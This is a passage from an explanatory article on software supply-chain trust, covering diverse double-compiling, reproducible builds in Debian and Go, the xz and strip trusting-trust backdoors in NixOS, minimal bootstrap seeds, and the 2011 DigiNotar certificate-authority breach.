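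Several more problems followed. GCC stored the name of the folder where Wheeler built it, so he had to use the same folder name for both builds. The build also relied on an outdated form of a standard command. The hardest problem to find was that GCC's build instructions copied one library from the previous stage, although the documentation said they rebuilt everything at each stage. As a result, the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced the library to rebuild, all seven files matched, including the main one of 6,247,750 bytes.

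This showed that DDC can handle a large, widely used compiler, but Wheeler had made the tested copy of GCC for the experiment, so the result did not show that the GCC on anyone's computer was clean. He also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system, which GCC needs to work.

Others have since used the method. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test of GNU Mes, a small C compiler that serves as a starting point for building a whole operating system. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux-based systems, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of DDC on a real executable apart from his own. He added that it raised confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems had many components in common and all used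 GCC. (The developers later got the same file with tcc.)

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to add a backdoor to Linux in two lines of code that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. The developers caught it, but if they had missed it, any faithful compiler would have included the backdoor in the executable. Source can also contain things that users would object to but that nobody hid very carefully. In 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs that reported on how they ran. Wheeler says that DDC would not typically detect this sort of code.

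The reader must also check P, the parent's source. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. The developers build version 3 with version 2, so the version 3 binary has the backdoor although its source is clean. If a tester applies DDC to version 3, P is the source of version 2. T compiles the backdoor into stage 1, stage 1 inserts it into stage 2, and stage 2 matches the version 3 binary. The first proof does not apply because P no longer describes a compiler that translates S accurately. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. He advises testing every release before anyone uses it to build the next, and reviewing every change to the source.

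Harmless variation in the output can spoil the comparison. Some file formats include the time the file was created. One early Java compiler ordered parts of its output by memory addresses, which could change between runs. Developers can usually remove such variation, but a tester who doesn't control the source may not be able to. She also needs a second compiler that can handle P. For a language with only one compiler, or a compiler that relies on unusual features, she may have to write one.

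The backdoor may also be outside the compiler. An infected operating system could show the tester a clean file and run a different one. To prevent this, she can use another computer to read the file directly from the disk. If she has all the source, she can also treat the operating system as part of "the compiler" and rebuild it.

Hardware is harder to check. Two good copies of a chip always differ in small ways, so there is no simple test of whether they are the same, and a result for one chip may not hold for the next. Chip designers often cannot find out what the finished chip should contain, because their contracts bar them from seeing parts of the design.

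### Can a proof replace the second compiler?

Some researchers have instead tried to prove that a compiler is correct. The best-known example in Wheeler's dissertation is CompCert, which compiles a large part of C. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the assembly code CompCert produces always behaves as the source code specifies.

Goerigk warned that a proof about a compiler's source code isn't enough, and his two Lisp compilers illustrate why. Someone could prove that the correct compiler's source has no errors, compile it with the corrupted compiler, and get the corrupted compiler back. The proof would still be valid, but the program on the computer would not be the one it was about. Wheeler reports Goerigk's conclusion that the proof has to extend to the binary code.

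The developers of CakeML, a compiler for a language related to Standard ML, proved their compiler correct in the proof assistant HOL4. They then ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, so that each step of the translation was also a step in a proof. This gave them a theorem about the compiler's actual machine code. No earlier copy of CakeML produced that code, so a backdoor could not have been passed down from one. Users still have to rely on HOL4, which was itself translated by an ordinary compiler, and on the theorem's description of how the processor works. An attacker could in principle target HOL4, but the backdoor would have to make it accept a false proof or output the wrong bytes.

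Verified compilers are usually less convenient than ordinary ones, partly because every optimisation needs its own proof. Wheeler suggests using them as the trusted compiler in DDC, where speed doesn't matter. This would provide evidence for what his own proofs have to assume about T. It would not work directly for GCC today, because GCC's developers decided in 2010 to allow C++ in its source code and CompCert translates only C.

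### Go's chain of earlier versions

The Go team keeps each version buildable with an earlier one, which has a similar effect to DDC. Under the current rule, version 1.N must build with version 1.M, where M is N − 2, rounded down to an even number. Go 1.24 therefore builds with Go 1.22, which builds with Go 1.20. The earlier steps were larger, with Go 1.20 building with Go 1.17, which builds with Go 1.4, which needs only a C compiler. A sceptical user can thus get from a C compiler of her choice to Go 1.24 in five builds.

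By itself, this gives her a new compiler but does not test the old one. If she then compares her Go 1.24 with the official download and they are identical, she has in effect done DDC with extra stages. Without such a chain, she would need another compiler that could handle the current source. Yrjan Skrimstad took that approach in a 2018 University of Oslo thesis, which Wheeler describes. Skrimstad built a trusting-trust attack in Go and then detected it with DDC, comparing the results from three different starting compilers.

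The chain also gives an attacker more places to hide a pop-up attack. The source of every version along the way acts as a parent's source, so a backdoor in the source of Go 1.17 could reach Go 1.24 even if nobody had tampered with the source of Go 1.24. The user could get the backdoor whichever C compiler she started from, because each compiler would have translated its source faithfully. To rule this out, she or someone she relies on would have to review the source of all five versions.

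## Do reproducible builds settle whether a program matches its source?

Reproducible builds settle whether a program matches its source only if the tools that built it are not compromised. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source and the same specified environment gets the same executable, bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the official download. A mismatch can expose tampering on the developers' build machine, but a compromised tool that both sides use will put the same backdoor into both files.

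The user who rebuilt Go 1.24 and compared the result with the official download relied on this property. Cox writes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that the Go team has made its builds come out the same on Windows, Mac or Linux, whichever earlier version of Go compiles them. With most software, the result depends much more on where and when it is built.

### Why the same source gives different files

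Although computers are deterministic, the same source and compiler can produce different files, because a build also picks up details of the moment and the machine. A program that shows its build date and time in an "About" window will differ between a build at 14:03 and one at 14:04. The name of the build folder can also end up in the file, as Wheeler found with GCC. A tool that packs files together may take them in whatever order the disk lists them. heise's *Debian 14* also mentions random build identifiers, and Cox mentions the name of the machine.

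Holger Levsen has worked on reproducible builds since 2014 for Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The slides for his May 2026 talk, *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), list timestamps as the most common cause of differences between builds, followed by build paths. He adds that backdoors might be among the causes too. Removing harmless differences therefore helps security, because nobody will investigate one suspicious mismatch among thousands of innocent ones.

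Most of the fixes are routine, such as replacing the clock time with a fixed date, sorting files before packing them, and leaving out folder names. To find what makes builds differ, developers use a file system designed to return files in an unusual order and a tool that shows where two builds differ. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs that Debian contributors have fixed.

### Who does the rebuilding?

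When Debian builds a package, it records the tools it used and their versions. The service reproduce.debian.net uses that record to recreate the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. Anyone can run a similar service, and five or six exist for Debian. Levsen urges others to set up more so that people don't have to put all their trust in him.

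The Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of Debian, also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. In the version of Debian now in preparation, 95.4 per cent of packages for ordinary PCs passed it. Some developers call the other test easier because it copies the original environment as closely as possible. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team replied that the other test is the one that matters to users, because it tests the files they install. That seems right for detecting a compromised build server, but copying the environment so closely is a weakness when trying to detect a compromised build tool.

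A successful rebuild protects a user only if her computer checks for it. In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian system requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package. The installation fails unless every package it depends on has been confirmed too. If, for illustration, each package had an independent 97.2 per cent chance of passing, a package that needed 30 others would install only about 41 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher for basic software, since every package in one of Debian's standard minimal images now passes.

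### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian has said since 2017 that packages "should" build reproducibly, but until recently this was only a goal. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) lists Debian among several large Linux distributions that had worked extensively on reproducibility but did not enforce it.

That changed on 9 May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian's software now blocks new packages from the testing branch if the rebuilding service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Debian uses testing to prepare its next stable version, Debian 14. In *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, Borisov expects that version in mid-2027. The rule does not affect the current stable version.

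Levsen gave these results on the day the rule took effect:

| Part of Debian | Share reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, packages for ordinary PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| Testing, packages that suit any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Current stable version, ordinary PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates to the stable version, ordinary PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

The rule has exceptions. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers who cannot fix a package to file a request explaining why. According to Levsen, the release team can also exempt whole groups of packages, as it currently does for the small ones that Debian's installer uses, and can ignore results for particular types of processor. Packages that have never been reproducible may stay in testing for now, so heise's headline calling reproducible builds mandatory is accurate for new packages but premature for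 old ones. Levsen regards reaching 100 per cent as a political decision, not a technical one, and has suggested it as the goal for the version after Debian 14.

The last few per cent of Debian packages, which still fail the reproducibility test, matter disproportionately. An attacker who controlled one of Debian's build machines would do best to alter one of these packages, because people already expect them not to match.

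Results vary a great deal elsewhere. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises work by Jens Dietrich and colleagues on 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Only 15.4 per cent of the rebuilds made by one automated tool, and 19.1 per cent of those made by another, were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that disregards differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2 per cent for one tool and 78.9 per cent for the other. This is a sensible compromise, but it is less simple than comparing bits because users now have to rely on the program that decides what is harmless.

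Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes a study in which Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had once reproduced exactly. They built 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those were still identical, so about 78 per cent passed overall. Most of the failed builds needed a component that was no longer available. Someone who suspects an old executable may therefore be too late to check it.

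### What rebuilding would have done about xz

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, investigated a half-second delay in remote logins to a Debian machine and traced it to a backdoor in xz, a compression library. Debian had modified its remote login program to load xz indirectly, and the backdoor let an attacker who held a particular key run any command on the machine. The backdoor had reached only test versions of Debian and some other systems. Cox thinks that within a few more months it would have been running in sensitive places worldwide.

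The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work to xz for about three years and had gained the right to publish its releases. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains how the attacker split the backdoor between two places. The harmful machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing. The instructions that unpacked it and built it into the library were only in the release archive, a bundle of source that Jia Tan prepared and signed separately. Someone who read the whole repository would have found nothing that activated the backdoor.

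The signature on the archive was genuine, and an ordinary rebuild would have passed too. Debian used the release archive as its source, so an independent rebuilder would have produced the same backdoored library from it. Reproducible builds check whether an executable matches the source the builder was given, and that source was malicious.

*Reproducible Builds* (2024), a blog post by the maintainer of the Rust language in openSUSE, another version of Linux, responds to the attention the topic received after xz. It says that reproducible builds have "no impact on the security of a supply chain" and take a lot of time and energy. The xz case supports a weaker claim, that they don't help when the attacker controls the source. They would help if the attacker controlled only the build, as in the attack on the software company SolarWinds. There, a hidden program waited for the compiler to start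 and swapped one source file while it ran. The company's repository stayed clean, so anyone who compiled the source on an uninfected machine would have got a different executable from the one SolarWinds shipped.

Malka argues that reproducibility could also have exposed the xz backdoor if someone had built xz twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and compared the two executables. The archive and the repository often differ for good reasons, since developers add ready-made manuals and build scripts to the archive so that users need fewer tools. Comparing the executables, rather than the archive and repository directly, would reveal a backdoor without flagging harmless differences such as extra manuals.

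This comparison would work only on a system where the backdoor switched itself on. The backdoor's installation script first checked whether it was running on a targeted system, so a comparison made anywhere else might have found no difference. Jia Tan could also have put the activating instructions in the repository, where both builds would have included them. But other developers were most likely to read them there, which the attacker evidently wanted to avoid.

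A project can also make the release archive itself reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project has done, so that anyone can check that it came from the repository. Recreating an archive after its release is harder. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes an attempt to recreate an xz archive that ended when the author could not set up the right version of one tool, Gettext. According to a project report reposted on longform.social, Lucas Nussbaum announced a Debian service called Debaudit in 2026, which tests whether Debian's source packages are faithful to their origins. Another service, reproduce.debian.net, tests whether the executables match the source packages.

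### A backdoor in a tool that only trims files

Even with honest source and a perfect rebuild, the build tools could be compromised. Thompson's attack used a compiler, and it was fragile because the compiler had to recognise particular lines of source code. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, built a version that never looks at source code. They put it in strip, a small utility that trims finished executables by removing function names and other information that the program doesn't need to run. (A leftover function name was one of the clues that gave Thompson's backdoor away.)

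They tested it on NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds its software from precise recipes. Like any distribution, NixOS needs some ready-made executables to start from, because it cannot compile a compiler without one. This bootstrap seed contains about twenty programs, including a C compiler and a copy of strip. NixOS uses the seed to build new versions of the same tools from source, then uses those to build the tools again. The seed can still affect the finished tools, even though they make no reference to it when they run.

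The researchers assumed an attacker who could replace one program in the seed but could not change any source code or recipe. Such an attacker might break into the machine that publishes the seed, or persuade the maintainers to accept a new one, much as Jia Tan won the trust of the xz project's maintainer.

A tool can carry this kind of attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The distribution has to use a ready-made copy of the tool before it can build one from source.
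2. An existing copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy.
3. The new copy later does the same job, so it gets to modify the copy after it.

Strip meets all three. The seed contains a copy, and NixOS by default runs strip on the executables in every package it builds, including the package that contains strip. Suppose the copy in the seed is infected. NixOS compiles a clean new strip from clean source, but the infected copy then adds the malicious code to the new file while trimming it. The new strip does the same to its successor, and the last one in the line trims nearly everything else in the distribution.

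The malicious code runs when an infected program starts, then lets the program continue as normal. If the program is strip, the code also copies itself into the files that strip is about to trim. In any other program, it could steal passwords or do whatever else the attacker wanted. The researchers made theirs print "You've been pwned!" so that they could count the infected programs. It printed nothing while NixOS was building packages, because unexpected output might have made a build fail.

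They built the complete graphical installer for NixOS with the infected seed, and every package built successfully. Of the 3,799 programs in the installer that a user could start, 3,791 ran from the command line, and 3,790 of those printed the message. These programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go. The language makes no difference because strip works on finished files.

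The web browser Firefox was the exception because its recipe tells the build process not to run strip, the infected tool, though nobody had chosen that setting as a defence.

The researchers also ran NixOS's functional tests, which start a virtual machine and simulate a user opening applications or installing the system from scratch. None of the tests failed, which shows that the infection did not disrupt the programs. But the tests check whether features work, so they would not be expected to detect a backdoor that leaves those features intact.

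The prototype is easy to find for anyone looking. It prints a message, labels its own code, and recognises strip by its file name. It handles only one family of processors and leaves shared libraries alone, and other distributions may not use strip in the same way. Malka and colleagues argue that an attacker could remove the obvious signs and let the code spread only from one strip to the next, perhaps for years, before it affected the real target. They did not build that version, but their experiment shows that one bad file among the twenty or so in a seed can reach almost every program in a working distribution.

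The team examined close to forty utilities that NixOS uses during its bootstrap. Besides strip, one other tool, patchelf, clearly meets the three conditions, because it adjusts finished executables so that they can find their libraries. The copying commands `cp` and `install` might also qualify, since the old version often installs the new one. Tools such as `tar`, which unpacks archives, do not normally rewrite executables, so a compromised version would lack this way of infecting its successor.

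### Why a rebuild agrees with itself

An independent rebuilder of NixOS normally downloads the same source and the same seed as everyone else. If the build is reproducible, the rebuilt files match the originals whatever the seed contains. For example, an infected copy of strip in the seed would insert the same malicious code in the same place each time, so the rebuilder would still confirm a match.

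In a paper that Reproducible Builds summarises in its June report, Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki point out that rebuilding cannot show whether the original build used the intended tools, and may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose keeping tamper-evident records of which files a build reads. Such a record would expose a builder who used the wrong copy of strip, but it would not help if the official copy was infected.

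Diverse double-compiling can miss the attack too, although it uses a second compiler. If a tester applies it to the C compiler in NixOS and changes nothing else, the tester's version comes from a different compiler but still goes through the infected strip at the end, as the official version did when NixOS built it. Both files then contain the malicious code, so they match.

This is a limit of testing the compiler alone. If the tester treated strip as part of "the compiler", as Wheeler suggested for the operating system, and ran the test on another system with a clean copy of strip, the files would differ and expose the attack. But it is hard to know how much to replace, and before this study few people would have thought strip needed checking.

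### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A tester could avoid choosing by replacing the entire seed. They would assemble a second seed, F, from an unrelated system's compiler, strip and other starting tools, then compare B(S, E) with B(S, F). As in diverse double-compiling, the final files should depend only on the source if the build runs through enough stages. An infected strip in one seed would therefore cause a mismatch unless the other seed contained the same backdoor. Any trace of the seed in the finished files would also cause a mismatch, so developers would have to remove those traces first. The Go team has removed such traces from its own compiler, but a whole distribution has many more places where they can remain.

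The other way is to make the seed so small that there is hardly anywhere to hide a backdoor, an approach called bootstrappable builds. GNU Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes (357, according to Malka). That is about sixty times the length of the six-byte function that returns 42, but still short enough for one expert to check by hand.

From there Guix builds a series of assemblers and simple compilers, ending with a modern C compiler, which is the kind of process Fisher proposed in 2018. One of the steps is GNU Mes, a C compiler on which people have already tried diverse double-compiling. Malka wrote in 2025 that developers were adapting the small seed for NixOS.

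A seed like this removes the first condition for the attack on strip, because it contains no prebuilt strip to infect. The first copy is built from source, using tools that were also built from source. The seed also makes an attack through the maintainers harder, because a reviewer can question a change to a 357-byte program line by line. When a new version of a seed contains twenty large executables, the reviewer can do little except trust whoever sent it.

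The two approaches work well together because a small seed lets people see exactly what they are starting from, and building from a second seed tests whether the result depends on the first. Both still require trust in the processor and operating system that run the first step, though repeating the bootstrap on different machines makes tampering there more likely to be noticed.

As with Go's chain of earlier versions, somebody also has to review the source of every tool used along the way. NixOS shipped the malicious version of xz because xz is part of its bootstrap. Its maintainers usually prefer source from a project's repository, but building xz that way requires the tool autoconf, which NixOS could not build without xz. They therefore used the release archive that Jia Tan had prepared. The backdoor did no harm in NixOS because its remote login program does not load xz. Starting the bootstrap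 from a 357-byte seed would not have kept the backdoor out if the build still used that archive.

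## What happened when DigiNotar was breached in 2011?

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 rogue certificates. Someone then used one of them to impersonate Google to a very large number of people in Iran. Users who doubt an executable can rebuild it from source, but they have no equivalent way to check whether an authority should have issued a certificate, so everyone depended on DigiNotar to notice the break-in and report it. DigiNotar noticed it on 19 July but did not disclose it, and the company was bankrupt two months later.

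Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar called in on 30 August. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report for the Dutch government, give these dates:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the servers that issue certificates |
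| 10 July | The first rogue certificate appears, and 282 more follow by midnight |
| 18 July | The intruder issues another 124 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar notices and starts revoking rogue certificates |
| 20 July | The last known batch appears, again of 124 |
| 4 August | Mass use of a rogue Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A user in Iran makes that certificate public |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes it |
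| 3 September | The Dutch government takes control of DigiNotar's operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates and certificates for legally binding electronic signatures. It also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's programme, which services such as vehicle and property registration relied on.

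DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a room that staff could enter only through interlocking doors, with a hand scan and a PIN code, but the servers were much easier to reach over the network. The intruder got in through web servers with outdated software, moved on to office machines and reached the certificate servers two weeks later. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), a single administrator's weak password opened all of the certificate servers.

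The intruder apparently never stole a private key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never lets a key out unencrypted. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN before the module would use a key. But some keys were active all the time, because the servers used them to automatically sign lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals. Anyone who controlled a server with an active key could have the module sign anything. After eight days of experiments, the intruder obtained a certificate for all of Google's sites.

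The 531 certificates carried 53 names, including those of Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and Mossad. Of the certificates, 187 bore the names of other certificate authorities, though Fox-IT found no evidence that these could be used to sign further certificates. A few contained boasts in Persian, one of which reportedly means "I will crack all encryption".

DigiNotar ran a daily test comparing the certificates its servers had issued with its back-office records. The test had stopped working, and when it resumed on 19 July it immediately found a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates over the next eight days and hired an outside security firm, which reported that the intruder had taken over two of the certificate servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had taken over all eight. On 28 July DigiNotar learned that someone in Iran had been checking whether a rogue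 certificate was still valid. Its staff nevertheless believed at the end of July that they had contained the incident. The Google certificate that the attacker was about to use was not among the 332, because DigiNotar's main database had no record of it.

### How a rogue certificate lets an eavesdropper pose as Google

Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out only if the browser has agreed its keys with the real site. An attacker with a rogue certificate can get between the two:

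1. The attacker diverts the user's traffic to a machine of their own. Fox-IT thought the attacker in Iran had most likely done this by planting false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses.
2. That machine presents the rogue certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
3. The certificate passes the browser's usual checks, so the browser accepts the connection as secure.
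4. The browser encrypts the user's password and messages with keys that the attacker shares. The attacker reads them, and can pass them on to the real Google so that everything seems to work, or simply show a false login page.

To intercept traffic without setting off a browser warning, an attacker needs both a rogue certificate and a way to divert the traffic. The damage can outlast the interception. Prins warned that the attacker could have copied users' login cookies, the small files that keep someone signed in, and used them to open a mailbox without the password. From the mailbox, the attacker could have reset the owner's Facebook and Twitter passwords. Prins therefore advised everyone in Iran at least to log out, and preferably to change their passwords.

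Browsers had one more check, which also failed. Many sent the certificate's serial number to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid. DigiNotar's server answered "good" unless the number was on its list of revoked certificates, even if it had no record of issuing that number. The technical standard of the time prescribed this answer. As a result, the server returned "good" for the rogue Google certificate 654,313 times.

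On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule and answered "revoked" for every serial number it didn't know. If it had done so in July, many browsers would have rejected the Google certificate even though nobody at DigiNotar knew it existed. The attacker could perhaps have got around this by blocking the browser's query, a possibility Mozilla (2011) had raised in March after a breach at another authority, Comodo. Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, accepted certificates without an answer unless the user changed a setting.

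### How many people did the attacker reach?

The log of those validity checks is the main evidence for the size of the attack. It records checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. The first three came on 30 July, from an address in Iran that had also connected to one of the web servers the intruder was using. The number of checks rose quickly from 4 August and was still rising when DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August.

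Hoogstraaten and colleagues call 300,000 a very rough approximation of the number of victims. A whole office can share one address, and one person can use several in a month. Some old browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, never sent validity requests, so their users don't appear in the log. An entry shows that a browser received the certificate, but not that its user typed in a password. It is safer to say, as the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom does in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), that the attacker probably intercepted hundreds of thousands of sessions.

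Nearly all of the traffic came from Iran, although Fox-IT's figures differ slightly. The interim report places over 99 per cent of the addresses there. The final report's summary gives 95 per cent of the addresses, but its detailed chapter gives 95 per cent as the share of requests (634,665 out of 665,974) and mentions about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be only 2 per cent of all the addresses. The 95 per cent figure is therefore probably right for requests and too low for addresses. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because most of the foreign addresses that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services that people use to hide their location or get around censorship.

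PBS's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) quotes a claim that someone had access to Iranians' Google accounts for almost two months. That is roughly the time between the certificate's creation and its discovery, but the log shows mass use for about three and a half weeks.

DigiNotar's server also returned "good" for eight other serial numbers that Fox-IT could not match to any certificate, none of which had more than 231 requests. These may have been tests, or attacks on a few chosen people, which could seriously harm them but would barely show up in a log like this one.

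### A warning in one browser

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran who called himself "alibo" asked on a Google help forum about a warning in his Chrome browser. He suspected his internet provider or his government. eWeek, a technology news site, reported that a friend with a different provider had the same problem. Alibo also posted the certificate, and according to Dark Reading's *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike confirmed that its signature was valid.

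Chrome rejected the certificate because it had an extra check for Google's own sites. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, had announced the check in May in the blog post *Public key pinning* (ImperialViolet, 2011). From version 13, Chrome contained a short list of public keys belonging to Google and a few authorities such as VeriSign and GeoTrust. The certificate chain for most Google sites had to include one of these keys. DigiNotar's chain did not, so Chrome refused the connection even though DigiNotar was on the general list of accepted authorities. *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (Palmer, 2011) credits this check with uncovering the affair and notes that Chrome users could not click past the warning. The attacker could still block these users from Gmail but could no longer read their mail.

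This defence worked because it did not depend on DigiNotar's honesty or competence, but it covered only Google's sites and any others that had asked Chrome's developers to add their keys by hand. If the attacker had used the rogue certificate for Facebook or Skype, Chrome would probably have accepted it. Many of the people who most needed Chrome also had trouble getting it. In the comments under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), several readers complained that American export rules prevented Iranians from downloading it.

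Another reader in the same discussion used a Firefox extension that reports whenever a site's certificate changes. For some weeks it had given many warnings about Google, which the reader attributed to Google using different certificates on different servers. That explanation may well have been correct, but as with Debian's harmless build differences, so many warnings about harmless changes could hide a real one. Chrome's list gave a much clearer signal because Google knew exactly which keys its own sites used.

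Although one Iranian commenter wrote that many friends had run into the problem in recent days, the mass interception had been going on for 24 days before the user "alibo" posted the question that exposed it.

### Why a clean log proved nothing

Fox-IT had to find out which of DigiNotar's certificate authorities had issued rogue certificates, so that browser makers could keep trusting the others. DigiNotar ran dozens of authorities, each with its own name and key, for customers that included ministries and professional bodies. Fox-IT could not rely on the activity logs, because each server stored its log on its own disk and the intruder had full control of all eight servers.

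Someone had clearly deleted entries from the databases, because the logs listed more rogue certificates than the databases did. The logs were incomplete too, with a gap of about eight hours on one server on the night of 2 July and a gap of six and a half hours on another on 11 July. Fox-IT also recovered 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, and one of them belonged to the Google certificate that the attacker used in Iran.

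The logs were protected by a signature that the certificate software could check. Two files failed this check and the rest passed. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how an intruder might have passed it without leaving a trace, by backing up the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the backup. The restored logs would be genuine ones from before the certificates were issued. So although suspicious entries in the logs were evidence of wrongdoing, their absence was not evidence that none had occurred.

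For the same reason, 531 is the minimum number of rogue certificates. Fox-IT recognised them by their conspicuous names, such as the CIA's. If the intruder had also issued one for a small Dutch town, it would have looked like DigiNotar's normal business.

The break-in also cast doubt on certificates issued before it. DigiNotar's software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one but a different key. A browser could not have told such a copy from the original. The servers' databases held about 124,000 certificates, including any that had expired, and Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any except those of one authority.

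DigiNotar's CCV authority issued certificates for electronic payments in shops. The intruder had also taken over its server, but the smartcard that activated its key had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. Records of when staff had used the other smartcards might have shown that the intruder had not used some of the other authorities' keys, but DigiNotar could not produce any. The hardware security module also kept a log, which the manufacturer recommended storing on a separate machine. DigiNotar had left it in the module, which erased it whenever the power was switched off. Fox-IT later advised authorities to keep vital logs on a separate server behind a one-way connection. Certificate Transparency, which came later, records certificates in public logs outside the authority's control.

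When browser makers began to drop DigiNotar, the Dutch government's computer emergency team assured Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government's certificates separately and that the intruder had not reached them. According to Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, Firefox therefore made an exception for those certificates. By 2 September, Fox-IT had found traces of the intruder on the server that issued them, along with two unexplained serial numbers. Although the server's logs passed the signature check and showed no rogue certificates, the government withdrew its assurance the next day, and Mozilla withdrew the exception.

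Mozilla first deleted DigiNotar's root certificate from Firefox, then realised that this was not enough. According to Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011), the browser could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another authority had vouched for DigiNotar, so Mozilla added an explicit instruction to reject such certificates.

### What the auditors had approved

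DigiNotar had passed its audits. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's internal audit service, describes a system of supervision in which an authority had to satisfy an independent, accredited audit firm that it met European and Dutch standards before issuing certificates. The firm then carried out a full examination every three years and a partial one every year, which usually ended in approval. DigiNotar's last audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

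That approval is hard to reconcile with what Fox-IT found. The web servers were outdated, a weak password gave access to every certificate server, and the machines Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. Some of this might have changed between March and June, but probably not all of it. Dirkx points out that audits varied a lot in depth. Some looked mainly at whether management had the right procedures, while others examined the technical set-up, and the government gave this difference little weight when it relied on the result. The auditors also never visited unannounced.

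Several bodies were supposed to be watching, and each relied on someone else's verdict:

- The Interior Ministry, which was responsible for PKIoverheid, relied on the auditor and assumed that DigiNotar kept its systems separate.
- The telecoms regulator, OPTA, worked from audit reports and from warnings by others. It usually asked for the reports around August and had not yet requested the one from March.
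- A national accreditation council supervised the audit firms.

Nobody in this chain had to test DigiNotar's network themselves. More supervisors would not have helped much while they all relied on the same audit. DigiNotar's contract also required it to report serious incidents to the government agency Logius. Such a report could have made up for a poor audit, but DigiNotar did not make one.

The government was badly prepared when the news came out. It didn't know how many DigiNotar certificates its departments had or what they used them for, so it couldn't tell which services would stop if browsers rejected them all. It persuaded Microsoft to delay a planned update in the Netherlands by a week. The delay kept services running but left Dutch users exposed for longer to certificates that the government itself no longer trusted. Dirkx judges the response quick and adequate but admits that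 luck played a part. For example, the worst finding arrived on a Friday, which left a weekend to deal with it.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar*, a later and wider inquiry published on 28 June 2012, examined how the government protects its digital communication with citizens. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the Board concluded that public bodies did not always have their digital security in order and so could not guarantee it. It held their directors responsible and found them much too far removed from the problem to give proper direction. The Board also criticised the government for relying too much on trust in its dealings with DigiNotar, without enough regular audits and supervision. In response, ministers set up a two-year task force to help ministries, provinces, municipalities and water boards improve.

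### Why did Comodo survive?

Comodo was a much larger authority, and an intruder had obtained rogue certificates from it four months earlier. On the evening of 15 March 2011, someone used the account of a Comodo partner, a firm that vetted applicants for it, to obtain nine certificates for sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla. An internal check at Comodo caught them almost immediately. Comodo revoked them and told Mozilla the next day. Apart from tests by Comodo and the companies concerned, Comodo's records showed only two checks of the certificates' validity, one from the attacker's address and one from close by.

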